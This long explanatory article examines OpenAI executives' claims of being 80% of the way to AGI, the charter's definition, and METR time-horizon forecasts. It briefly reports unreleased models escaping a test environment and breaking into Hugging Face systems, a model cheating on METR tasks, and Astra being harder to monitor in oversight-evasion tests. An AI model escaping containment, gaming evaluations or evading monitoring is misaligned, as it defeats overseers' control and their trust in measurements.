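# Mark Chen's August 2026 estimate that OpenAI was 80% of the way to AGI

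## What Mark Chen said and what AGI means here

In August 2026 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, estimated that the company was 80% of the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means a machine whose abilities are about as broad as a person's, and building it has long been a declared goal of OpenAI. Alex Heath's *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (2026), a TIME article based on extensive interviews with OpenAI's leaders, made the estimate public on August 26.

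Chen worked in finance before moving into AI. At OpenAI he led the teams that created the image generator DALL-E, developed the programming model Codex and gave GPT-4 the ability to take in images, according to the notes to *Tech Unheard Episode 7*, a podcast from the chip designer Arm. He now manages research jointly with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, and his job includes deciding how much computing power each project gets. Few people can know OpenAI's unreleased models better. He is also an executive of a company that was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a claim to be close to AGI could help it raise money.

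The 80% figure is more certain than Chen's exact wording. Two secondary accounts, both in Chinese, report the estimate. Dong Jing's *OpenAI押注Astra* ("OpenAI bets on Astra"), written for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, says that Chen estimated OpenAI had completed "80%" of the path to AGI, with only the figure in quotation marks. TMTPost's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* ("OpenAI says it will achieve AGI by year's end"), a critical article of September 6, puts the whole Chinese phrase for "80% of the way" in quotation marks. The wording about a path may therefore be Chen's or a reporter's. Neither account mentions a measure behind the number or the question Chen was answering.

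Two of Chen's colleagues spoke about AGI in the same TIME article. Sam Altman, the chief executive, expected OpenAI to have an internal system that qualified as AGI by the end of 2026, but conceded that the company was not quite there yet. Accounts of his forecast differ slightly. eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026) describes a system the company would call AGI, while Dong describes one that Altman personally would be willing to call AGI, which is an easier condition to meet. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, said that people looking back in two years might remember this as the moment AGI was born. Chen's 80% and Altman's forecast both imply that AGI was close but had not arrived, while Brockman's remark leaves open that it had arrived and nobody could yet tell. All three were talking about the same company in the same month, so they probably differed more in what they counted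 as AGI than in what they knew about the technology.

### What OpenAI had in August 2026

The model behind this optimism was Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released. In early August Altman showed it to large business customers, with TIME present. In one part of the demonstration, 16 agents worked on a research-level mathematics problem. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a multi-step task without a person directing each step. The agents divided the problem among themselves, worked on the pieces separately, and combined the results into a complete proof. In the other part, Astra operated ordinary desktop software, moving between applications to create and edit material at a speed that, according to Dong, astonished the audience.

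Altman expected Astra to be the first model that "actually invents new things in a way that matters", which he called "a very AGI-like thing", according to eWeek, which quoted him from TIME. TMTPost noted that "AGI-like" is a hedge, a fair point because a model can have one property of AGI and lack others. Altman also expected Astra to lead to agents that keep working for long periods. Pachocki gave a more concrete example. He said Astra could take a paper or an idea for an experiment, run the experiment inside OpenAI's own code and return the results, which had previously taken a researcher a week. He said this met OpenAI's goal for the year of an "automated research intern".

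The proof is the more impressive of the two demonstrations. The desktop work may matter more for Chen's estimate, because much office work consists of moving material from one program to another. But sellers choose the tasks in customer demonstrations, so success on two of them is weak evidence about the tasks left out. Accounts of the demonstration in English or Chinese also relay TIME's reporting secondhand and can get details wrong. Dong, for instance, says that unreleased OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into systems of the AI company Hugging Face a few days after the demonstration. But Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) was already writing about the breach on July 27, in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*.

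When the TIME article appeared, OpenAI's executives would not estimate a release date for Astra, which still had to pass a new safety review. OpenAI released it eight days later, on September 3, as GPT-6 Astra, and Brockman closed that day's press briefing by welcoming reporters to "the AGI era". Chen made his estimate shortly before the release, when OpenAI's leaders had used the model but most of the public had not.

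### The definition in OpenAI's charter

OpenAI's charter, the statement of principles meant to guide the company, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). A system passes this economic test by doing the work, whether or not it understands anything or reasons the way people do. TMTPost argues that OpenAI chose this definition so that it could measure progress in tasks completed and revenue earned and avoid arguments about consciousness.

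The definition leaves unclear what 100% would look like, though. "Most" presumably means more than half, but work could be measured by wages, workers, hours or distinct tasks, and the choice can change whether a system qualifies. Suppose office jobs employ 40% of workers and pay 55% of wages. A system that beats people at every office job but can do nothing else would qualify if work is measured by wages, but not if it is measured by number of workers.

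"Economically valuable" has a similar problem. The natural reading is work that someone pays for, which leaves out most housework and care within families. Under that reading, the target also changes as AI improves. Once a machine does a job cheaply, employers pay less for it, so the job counts for less in any total weighted by pay. The charter's phrase also doesn't exclude physical work. If nursing, plumbing and fruit picking count, it is much harder for a system confined to a computer to reach "most" than if only desk work counts.

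"Outperform" is also ambiguous. The comparison could be with an average worker, a trained professional or the best person in the field, and it could concern quality, speed or cost. The choice of measure matters for a system like Astra, which operates desktop software. An agent that fills in a spreadsheet in a tenth of the time outperforms a clerk on speed even if the clerk makes fewer mistakes. "Highly autonomous" is vague too. A system may do each hour's work better than people and still fall short of the definition because a person has to check it every hour.

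The definition can still be used. Researchers could give each term a precise meaning and test a system against the result. Different choices of meaning would probably lead to the same conclusion about a system that was far ahead of people at nearly everything. They lead to different conclusions about systems near the boundary, which are the systems a company is talking about when it puts itself at 80%.

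TMTPost takes a harsher view, that AGI has become a moving target whose arrival OpenAI can announce on its own schedule. It argues that the 80% was marketing language unless, by the end of 2026, OpenAI can point to an internal system that is clearly better than people across a broad set of economically valuable tasks, sampled independently and not picked for a demonstration. Independent sampling is a good requirement, but the test is too demanding for Chen's claim, since a system that passed would be at or near 100%. Failure would count against Altman's year-end forecast but leave Chen's August estimate of 80% largely unaffected.

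A great deal of money once depended on the definition of AGI. Under OpenAI's original partnership with Microsoft, as TMTPost describes it, Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology and its share of the revenue were to end once a panel of independent experts verified that AGI had arrived. Under an amendment of April 27, 2026, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, which are capped, run until 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technical progress. So by August, an OpenAI executive's claim to be close to AGI mattered much less to the contract, and outsiders had less reason to check it.

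It is also unclear whether Chen had the charter in mind. Both eWeek and Dong give its definition of AGI near the executives' remarks, but neither reports that Chen referred to it.

### What Chen has said elsewhere about AGI

Chen's other interviews suggest a somewhat different goal. In an earlier joint interview, he and Pachocki described an automated researcher, a system that discovers new ideas, as OpenAI's main goal. One of them added that the next milestones would involve real progress on things that matter economically, but machine-made transcripts don't reliably identify which of them was speaking.

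Chen had also discussed AGI two months before the TIME article, in *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026), a Latent Space podcast episode dated June 25. Asked whether AI research still needed completely new bets, he said there were some, though probably not many. He said he hoped the host felt that AGI was "coming soon". He said models were getting closer to producing more of the innovations themselves and to doing "self-sustained research", which he called one of the big goals of OpenAI's research. He thought there was little time left for people to make large bets before that point.

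If the 80% measures progress toward self-sustained research, the estimate is narrower than the charter would suggest. A system could run AI research without people and still be unable to do most of the jobs in the economy, so being 80% of the way to the first ability need not mean being 80% of the way to the second. Chen may not care much about this gap if he expects such a system to work out the rest quickly, but that would be a further prediction about what automated research can achieve.

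Chen probably did not arrive at 80% by counting breakthroughs, with four out of five achieved. In the same conversation, the host mentioned researchers who think AGI is still two or three breakthroughs away, with continual learning (a model's ability to go on learning after its training) as one candidate. Chen did not accept that framing. He said he did not know what he would count as a breakthrough, that there were "many shots on goal" and that he was "pretty sure it'll work".

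Chen's 80% also seems unlikely to have come from an average of benchmark scores. He told the podcast that the field was in an "evals crisis", meaning a crisis in the tests developers use to measure what a model can do. There are few tests that everybody trusts, and models already get nearly full marks on the best-known ones. Developers can also inflate a score by training a model on problems very like those in the test, which he called "benchmaxing". The higher score is then a poor guide to how the model does elsewhere. His remedies were to keep making new tests, use a representative mixture of them, bring in outside organizations, and keep the people who write the tests apart from the people who improve the models. He also valued releasing models and watching where they fail in real use and how long a task they can handle. This fits with his remark that he had liked trading because "you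 can't cheat the real world" in that field.

In June Chen also acknowledged two weaknesses in AI models. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error against a score, had worked best in mathematics and computer science, where an answer is right or wrong, and had struggled in fields such as creative writing, where two experts can disagree about the same piece. People also naturally apply lessons from one task to the next, an ability many researchers were still trying to give models. Both weaknesses matter for the charter definition, because a lot of paid work is hard to grade and depends on what a worker has learned on the job. Chen may have thought in August that Astra had partly fixed them, but if not, the remaining 20% includes some of the harder problems.

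### What a percentage needs

A claim to be some percentage of the way to a goal has four parts: a start, an end point, a scale and a measurement. The end point is the state that counts as 100%. The scale is the rule that turns the measured quantity into a percentage. On the simplest scale, a linear one, progress is the distance covered so far divided by the whole distance:

progress = (current value − starting value) ÷ (final value − starting value)

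The choice of scale can affect the percentage as much as the measurement itself. Suppose progress is measured by the length of task a system can complete, and that this length started at one hour, is now 16 hours, and must reach 32 hours for AGI. On a linear scale, the system has covered 15 of the 31 hours, or about 48%. On a logarithmic scale, which counts doublings, it has made four of the five doublings, or 80%.

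Reports of Chen's remark give only one of the four parts, the end point, and they don't specify whether by AGI he meant the charter definition, self-sustained research or something else. They give no starting point, which could be OpenAI's founding, its first language model or a machine with no abilities. The only indication of scale is the image of a road, which suggests equal steps, if the image is Chen's. His stated belief in "being on the exponential" would fit a logarithmic scale better. The reports also give no measurement. TMTPost objects that nobody outside OpenAI can check the denominator of Chen's 80%, and outsiders can't check the numerator either.

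## What Greg Brockman and Sam Altman have said about whether AGI has arrived

Brockman twice put OpenAI at about 80% of the way to AGI in the spring of 2026, before Chen did. Unlike Chen, he gave some indication of what was missing. By September he was saying that an "AGI era" had begun. Over the same months, Altman both forecast AGI and dismissed the term.

### Brockman's percentages in the spring

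The first figure comes from a podcast interview that Alex Kantrowitz published as *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. The remark dates from about April 1, since Buntz (2026), writing on April 2 in *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we're to AGI*, placed it in the same week. Kantrowitz said Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, believed AGI had been achieved, and asked whether Brockman agreed. Brockman said that people define AGI differently, that many would apply the word to existing systems, and that where to draw the line was more a feeling than a science. "So you're not there yet," Kantrowitz said. Brockman replied, "I'd say I'm basically like 70-80% there."

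That could mean that OpenAI had covered 70–80% of the distance to AGI. It could also mean that Brockman was 70–80% of the way to agreeing with Huang, which would fit the question and the words "I'm there". In that case the figure would not measure progress, because someone can be 80% convinced that a system is AGI without having a particular missing 20% in mind. Brockman's next sentence, "So I think we're quite close", makes the first meaning more likely, and Kantrowitz took it that way in the heading for that part of the interview.

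Brockman expected AGI within a couple of years. He thought it would still be "jagged", meaning far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, but that its minimum level of ability would rise until it could do "almost any intellectual task of how you use your computer". This standard leaves out physical work, which makes it easier to meet than the one in OpenAI's charter, but it requires "almost any" task rather than "most", which makes it harder. A system that beat people at two thirds of desk work and failed at the rest would not meet Brockman's standard, though it could meet the charter's if only desk work counted.

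Brockman also told Kantrowitz that the models released around December 2025 had gone from doing about 20% of "your tasks" to about 80%. He didn't connect this second 80% with his estimate for AGI, and his examples were mostly about programming, so the match may be a coincidence. Still, it is the closest thing to a measurement in what he said.

Brockman gave the second figure under oath, as a witness in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, who helped found the company, alleged that it had breached a charitable trust. Lopatto and Lawler (2026), covering the trial live for The Verge, reported that Brockman testified OpenAI was 80 percent of the way to AGI. He said this on May 4, his first day on the stand, since Bloomberg Law's *Brockman Says Musk’s Lack of AI Knowledge Was Concern at OpenAI* (2026) describes Tuesday, May 5, as his second. He said the models were "smart and capable but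 they're not fully connected to the world", and that society was still working out how to integrate them.

Brockman's testimony may not be better evidence than a podcast, even though he was under oath, because he was answering OpenAI's own lawyers and the case did not depend on the number. Rocket Drew wrote in The Information that AGI was present throughout the trial but was not discussed directly. The judge had told the jury that "this isn't a technical case".

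Brockman used the same figure in May, three months before Chen gave it to TIME. Chen may have reached it independently or repeated a number that colleagues were using. If both men had used the same measure, the matching figures would imply no progress toward AGI from May to August, while OpenAI was training Astra. More likely, they used different measures or none at all.

### From a percentage to an era

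In TIME, Brockman suggested that people might look back on the present as the moment AGI was born. He repeated the idea at the press briefing for Astra's release on September 3. Gizmodo, citing Wired, quoted him as saying that if people looked back in a couple of years and asked when AGI was created, "I think it's going to be about this time". His reported remarks from August onward contain no percentage.

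Brockman was vaguer about whether AGI had already arrived. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes the technology site The New Stack's report on the briefing. Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he said that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

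Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI and left users to decide whether Astra qualified. The words it quotes from him are weaker: "I think it might be about this model." The reported belief may therefore be a reporter's summary of a more hedged statement.

Brockman explained the change in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, which was conducted before the announcement and published the day after the release. He said OpenAI had once expected a single point in time that everyone would recognize as AGI, but it "hasn't played out like that at all". He thought the world was "into the AGI era now" and that the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold", but he did not say which.

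He took the same position in an interview with the venture capital firm a16z. IT Home's *OpenAI联合创始人布罗克曼：人类已迈入通用人工智能时代* (2026) ("OpenAI co-founder Brockman: humanity has entered the AGI era"), a Chinese news report of September 15, says that he credited two abilities of models like Astra: working alone for long periods and operating a computer. He said the main question would gradually shift from when AGI would arrive to how to use such systems. Those two abilities are the closest he came to a criterion for the new era, but he did not specify what level a model has to reach in either.

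### Whether Chen and Brockman disagree

Chen estimated how close OpenAI was to AGI, while Brockman, by September, was describing an era whose beginning people would recognize afterwards. An era can begin before what it is named after is complete, as the railway age began when most towns had no station. If that is all Brockman meant, OpenAI could be in the AGI era and still be 80% of the way to AGI.

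Brockman's phrase "most people's AGI threshold" offers another way to reconcile them. Suppose that, on some scale of ability, Chen's threshold for AGI is 100 and Astra is at 80. Five other people have thresholds of 60, 70, 75, 90 and 100. Astra has passed three of those five, so most of these people would say AGI is here, while Chen would say it is still 20 points away. Everyone in this example agrees about what Astra can do and differs only in how they use the word "AGI".

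The two claims conflict if both men use the same definition. Under the charter's definition, Chen's estimate was too low if Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work, and if it doesn't, "AGI era" refers to the period leading up to AGI. Brockman's April test leaves the same two possibilities, because a model that can do almost any intellectual task on a computer would be all the way to AGI, not 80%. Chen's estimate conflicts most sharply with the belief Axios attributes to Brockman. TIME published the estimate eight days before the briefing, and OpenAI already had Astra when Chen spoke, so a new discovery is unlikely to explain the difference.

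His comments to Stratechery are easier to reconcile with Chen's estimate. If the next model is the first to reach AGI, then Astra fell short, as Chen's figure implies. There is also no conflict if Chen meant AI that can do AI research by itself, since Astra could be better than people at most office work and still need researchers to direct it.

Brockman left the date of AGI's arrival to hindsight but named no evidence that would settle it in 2028, so his remark is mostly a prediction about what people will say by then. Economists, by contrast, use figures on output and employment when they date the start of a recession months after the event. Siegler doubts even Brockman's prediction, arguing that there may never be a single moment when everything changed.

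### What was missing in the spring, and whether Astra supplied it

In the spring Brockman gave two reasons why the models fell short of AGI. They were uneven, failing at some basic tasks that any person can do, and they were not fully connected to the world. He had told Kantrowitz in April that solving the second problem would require, among other things, models that were better at using computers. He said a model that could properly operate a desktop would be able to do anything its user could, but companies would also need ways to give it credentials, log its actions and observe its work.

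Much of the technical part of this arrived with Astra. Earlier models had mostly used other software through connectors, pieces of code that each link a model to one program. Developers had to write a separate connector for every program, connectors often exposed only part of what a person could do there, and some programs had no interface for a connector to use. Brockman told Stratechery that computer use had "crossed the threshold for me" and that Astra was almost a "universal connector".

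The launch material partly supports him. Axios describes a video demonstration in which Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while also searching for food and booking a tennis court. OpenAI says the model can lay out a circuit board in engineering software and draft a tax return from a wage statement. According to TechSpot, Astra finished tasks on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, in about 40 minutes, compared with 75 for OpenAI's previous model. That is a large gain in a few months, but it doesn't show whether Astra outperforms an office worker, because the comparison is with another model.

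It is harder to tell whether Astra is less uneven. TechSpot reports that it scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but that is evidence about the model's best abilities and not much about its weakest ones. Its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 is more relevant, because that test uses unfamiliar puzzle games that people can work out without training. That score removes one well-known example of machines failing where people succeed, but it doesn't show that the model can handle an awkward expense system or an unclear instruction from a manager. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* points out that the launch results omitted one of OpenAI's own benchmarks of economic work, the kind of test closest to the charter's definition.

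Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI was still working on guardrails, oversight and tracking for companies that let Astra act in their software. Axios reports that OpenAI acknowledged the new model was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight. A company that can't follow what an agent is doing has good reason to keep a person checking it, which makes it harder to call the agent "highly autonomous", as OpenAI's charter requires.

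Altman thought that people's habits were a large part of the obstacle. Huxiu's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026) ("Sam Altman's latest interview") reports, in Chinese, on his August 23 interview with the podcaster David Senra. Altman said that after GPT-4 appeared in 2023 he had expected AI to reshape the software industry quickly, and he admitted that he had underestimated the inertia of people and of the economy. He gave himself as an example, saying that he had Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other computer work, but still opened his email, copied and pasted text and kept to-do lists as he had for twenty years. He also said that models lacked enough information about their users' work, and that better products could fix this.

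Slow adoption probably does not belong in an estimate of progress toward AGI, because OpenAI's charter defines AGI by what a system can do. A system that could outperform people at most paid work would be AGI even if companies took ten years to start using it. But when Brockman explained his 80% in court, he included society's difficulty in integrating the models. Some of the remaining 20% may therefore have been adoption, which OpenAI can't complete through research. If so, he could have moved from "80 percent" in May to "the AGI era" in September partly because he stopped counting adoption.

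### Altman's view of the term

In January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to" build AGI (Goldman, 2025, *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*). But in an interview published the same month, he called AGI "a very sloppy term" and said that some people would count each of the five levels OpenAI uses to describe progress as AGI, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*. By August he was saying that the term was not useful.

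Altman's later statements differ on whether AGI has arrived. Around the end of 2025, he suggested on Kantrowitz's podcast that AGI might already have "whooshed by", Windows Central reported. In July 2026, according to Long Yue's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年* ("Altman reviews OpenAI's hardest year"), he said on the podcast Invest Like the Best that AGI was "very close" and that GPT-5.6, the model before Astra, was near the threshold. In August he gave TIME his forecast of an internal system by the end of the year.

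Then, days before Astra's release, Altman reportedly told a podcast that AGI was "a very poorly defined term" and an "irrelevant marketing term". These quotes come from a weak source, *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026), which is a blog post written by an AI model. The post doesn't name the podcast, though it lists The Guardian's report on the launch among its sources. It dates the remark to two days before the release in its headline but "a few days" before in its text. The sentiment does match what Altman had been saying since 2025.

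These statements contradict one another if AGI means the same thing in all of them, since AGI cannot have already arrived and still be very close seven months later. They make more sense if Altman means different things by the term at different times. In that case, outsiders can learn little from his forecast until he says which meaning he intends. He would be predicting that by December OpenAI will have a system he is willing to call AGI, a term he considers poorly defined.

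### The end of the Microsoft clause

For years Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology and revenue depended on the definition of AGI. The companies' 2019 agreement, made public as an exhibit in the Musk trial, defined AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter (Lopatto and Field, 2026). The provision for an expert panel to verify AGI came later, when OpenAI restructured in 2025.

The amendment of April 27, 2026 ended that link and gave OpenAI more freedom to get computing power from Microsoft's competitors, such as Amazon. Alex Heath, who wrote the TIME article, concluded in the Sources article *OpenAI goes to court as AGI loses its meaning* that this freedom was worth more to OpenAI than whatever AGI meant.

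When Brockman told Kantrowitz that he was 70–80% there, a plain "yes" from OpenAI's president could still have raised questions about the contract. By May 4 the amendment was a week old, and when a reporter at the September launch asked whether OpenAI was making a formal declaration, Brockman himself mentioned that the trigger was gone. He had become freer to say that AGI had arrived. That doesn't show that the contract had held him back, because OpenAI also built a much stronger model in the same months, and that alone would be enough reason to change his mind.

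### Altman's year-end forecast

Altman's forecast runs until December 31, 2026. It is about a system inside OpenAI, so the company could have a system he considers AGI without releasing or announcing it.

Astra in its August form was evidently not that system, since Altman had already demonstrated it to customers when TIME reported his view that OpenAI had not quite reached AGI. His forecast therefore depended on something more, perhaps a stronger model, further training, or agents that could keep working for much longer. Yet a week later Brockman told reporters that AGI's arrival "might be about this model". OpenAI's chief executive and its president had used the same system but disagreed about whether it was AGI, or at least defined AGI differently.

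## How a percentage of progress turns into a date

Chen didn't say when OpenAI would reach AGI, and Altman gave a date but no measure of progress. Together, their statements suggest that OpenAI expected to cover the remaining 20% in about four months. But turning "80% of the way" into a date requires choosing a scale for measuring progress and assuming how fast it will continue.

The crudest method assumes that progress is steady over time. OpenAI's founders announced the company in December 2015. If it covered 80% of the distance in the 10.7 years to August 2026, the other 20% would take until the spring of 2029. Steady progress is a poor assumption, because AI has improved much faster in recent years than it did in 2016.

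### A worked example

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that progress toward AGI consists of completing longer and longer tasks, measured by the working time a skilled person would need. Suppose also that this progress starts at one-minute tasks and ends at one-month tasks (167 working hours), and that the task length AI can handle doubles every four months.

Here a linear scale counts hours and a logarithmic scale counts doublings. If S is the start, E the end point, p the share of the distance covered and D the doubling time, then:

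linear scale: current length = S + p × (E − S)

logarithmic scale: current length = S × (E ÷ S)^p

on either scale: time left = D × log₂(E ÷ current length)

Going from one minute to 167 hours takes 13.3 doublings. Setting p to 80% gives these results:

| Scale | Task length at 80% | Doublings left | Time left | End point reached, counting from August 26, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | about 134 hours | 0.32 | 1.3 months | early October 2026 |
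| Logarithmic | about 26.5 hours | 2.7 | 10.6 months | mid-July 2027 |

The two dates are nine months apart, although the percentage, the end point and the speed are the same. One system can do a job that takes a person more than three weeks, while the other can do one that takes about three days.

On the linear scale, the time left hardly depends on the start or end point, because going from 80% to 100% always means that task length grows by a quarter. On the logarithmic scale, both matter. If the end point is a one-year task instead of a one-month task, the last 20% takes 13.5 months. If the start is a one-second task instead of a one-minute task, it takes 15.4 months, so the choice of starting point, which has nothing to do with AGI, can move the date by almost five months.

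### METR's measurements

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures something close to the quantity in the example. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled contractors attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR measures each task's length by averaging the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task about six times, and METR fits a curve to the results that relates the agent's chance of success to task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the agent has a 50% chance of success.

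Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

where p is now the chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, α reflects the agent's ability and β reflects how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α ÷ β). The horizon describes how difficult a task the agent can do, and not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish several times faster than people.

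METR published its latest results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information, the main findings are that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is much faster than the long-run doubling time of about 196 days, which METR (2026) estimated in January from data going back to 2019.

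With a horizon of 40 hours, Astra would be 84% of the way to one-month tasks on the logarithmic scale and 24% on the linear one. The 84% is close to Chen's 80%, but probably by coincidence, because using one-year tasks as the end point lowers it to 67%. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, Astra's successors would reach one-month tasks around April 2027.

These calculations are less precise than they look, partly because METR has had trouble measuring the strongest models. By May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks took people that long. In June, METR could not settle on a figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from before Astra, because the model cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs out, and more than 270 hours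 if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. On the example's logarithmic scale, they would put the model at 71%, at 91% or past the end point. The November suite has longer tasks, but Faisal reports that most of the human completion times for them are estimates.

The speed of progress is better established than the current position. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In the worked example, that would move the date by almost five months.

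A logarithmic scale also counts every doubling of task length equally, though some doublings are much harder for AI than others. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks was for 26 AI models and found that difficulty barely rose between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. In the worked example, the range from 2 to 30 minutes accounts for 29 of the 100 percentage points, so a model could gain nearly a third of the scale with only a modest improvement. The longest tasks in their data took about 30 hours. Almost all of the example's last 20% covers longer tasks than that, and nobody knows whether their difficulty rises slowly or steeply with length.

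### Other kinds of work

The horizon also depends on the kind of work. In another January note, METR (2026) reported that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. At four months per doubling, that puts computer use about two years behind. Astra has probably closed much of this gap, since operating a computer is one of its main advances. But in the same note, METR gave Claude 4.5 Sonnet a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. If AGI has to cover most paid work, its date depends on the slower fields as well as software.

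Judgment is another weak point. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a new exercise in which models designed tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was still "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were clearly below it. But METR has few tasks of this kind and can't yet fit a trend to them. Epoch AI, a research group, found that several measures of AI ability began to rise faster around 2024, when developers released the first reasoning models, but warned that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose results are hard to check.

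*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) criticizes the use of METR's chart for forecasts by comparing it with data on AI's work inside OpenAI and Google. Faisal reports that Naam puts the horizon for real tasks, at an 80% success rate, at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long. Sixteen minutes would be 30% of the way along the example's logarithmic scale. Part of the gap arises because METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, while employees' requests often aren't. People also fail at some of their colleagues' requests, so a person might not reach 80% on them. Still, a forecast about paid work should give more weight to requests from real employees than to tasks chosen because a computer can grade them.

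### Testing the estimate against Altman's date

Altman expected a system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he and Chen meant the same thing by AGI, OpenAI had to gain the remaining 20 percentage points in the little over four months from August 26 to December 31, or about 5 points a month.

Earlier statements imply a much slower pace. Brockman said OpenAI was 70–80% of the way to AGI at the start of April, and Chen said 80% almost five months later. If both used the same scale, OpenAI gained between 0 and 10 points in that time, or 0 to 2 points a month. Covering the remaining 20 points would take until the end of June 2027 at 2 points a month, and OpenAI would never reach AGI if it gained none.

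On the worked example's logarithmic scale, progress is a steady 1.9 percentage points a month, so a system at 80% in late August would have been at 71% at the start of April, within Brockman's range. On the linear scale, it would have been at only 35%. Brockman's and Chen's figures fit the logarithmic scale much better. Altman's date fits the linear scale, on which the last 20% takes less than six weeks. Reaching AGI by then on the logarithmic scale would require task length to double every 1.6 months, more than twice as fast as METR's latest trend.

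There are good reasons to doubt that Brockman and Chen used the same scale, though. They may have meant different things by AGI, and either man's idea of it could have become more demanding as the models improved, which would hide real progress. Both also gave round numbers. If each figure could be off by 5 points, the change from April to August could be anything from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 20. A gain of 20 would be about 4 points a month, close to the pace Altman needed. Altman's standard may also be lower than Chen's. If he would call a system AGI when Chen puts it at 90%, the required pace falls by half.

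### If AI speeds up the research

All these dates are based on progress continuing at the same speed. It could speed up if AI does a growing share of the work of improving AI, as OpenAI hopes its automated researchers will.

The best outside evidence is about a competitor, Anthropic, and comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on the company's internal data. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up, a figure unrelated to Chen's 80%.

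Doubling the speed in the worked example would cut the time left on the logarithmic scale from 10.6 months to 5.3, and tripling the speed would cut it to 3.5, early enough for Altman's date. But this probably counts the same gain twice, because AI's help with research may be part of the reason the example's four-month doubling time is already much shorter than the long-run 196 days. Starting from the 196-day doubling time, progress would have to be about four times as fast to meet Altman's date, a speedup outside METR's range for Anthropic.

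The speed could also keep rising. If each doubling took half as long as the one before, starting from four months, the last 20% would take 6.7 months and end in March 2027. Lifland and colleagues, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, moved their dates earlier because of METR's findings. They all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" is likely to arrive in 2027. Roughly, this means that a company forced to choose would keep its AI researchers over the best human ones. That is close to the self-sustained research that Chen has described as a goal.

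In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) also expects full automation of AI research sooner than before, but is less sure that progress will keep accelerating afterwards. Researchers need computing power to test ideas, and AI can produce ideas faster than a company can build data centers. Davidson argues that a twofold speed-up without hitting this limit is evidence against the strongest forms of this objection, though the limit could still appear later.

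METR's measure might also speed up for a purely statistical reason. People succeed less often on longer tasks, and the LessWrong discussion *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* considers comparing AI with people's success rate at each task length instead of with a fixed 50%. If an AI's success rate falls no faster with length than people's does, there may be no length at which people overtake it, which would make its horizon infinite. One participant found such a jump plausible but called the trend noisy and preferred to extrapolate the ordinary horizons.

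### Why the last part can take longest

Experience with large software projects suggests the opposite. In a pattern called the 90% syndrome, reported progress rises on schedule to 80 or 90%, then almost stops while the work continues. In 1988, Tarek Abdel-Hamid, who built computer simulations of software projects, traced this to a combination of two causes. Managers underestimate the size of the job at the start, and early on, when there is little finished work to inspect, they judge progress by how much of the budget the team has used.

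Suppose a team plans 100 days for a project that needs 150. On day 80 the manager reports 80%, though the team has done only 53% of the work. The reported figure stalls as the team discovers work the plan left out, and the last 20 points take 70 days.

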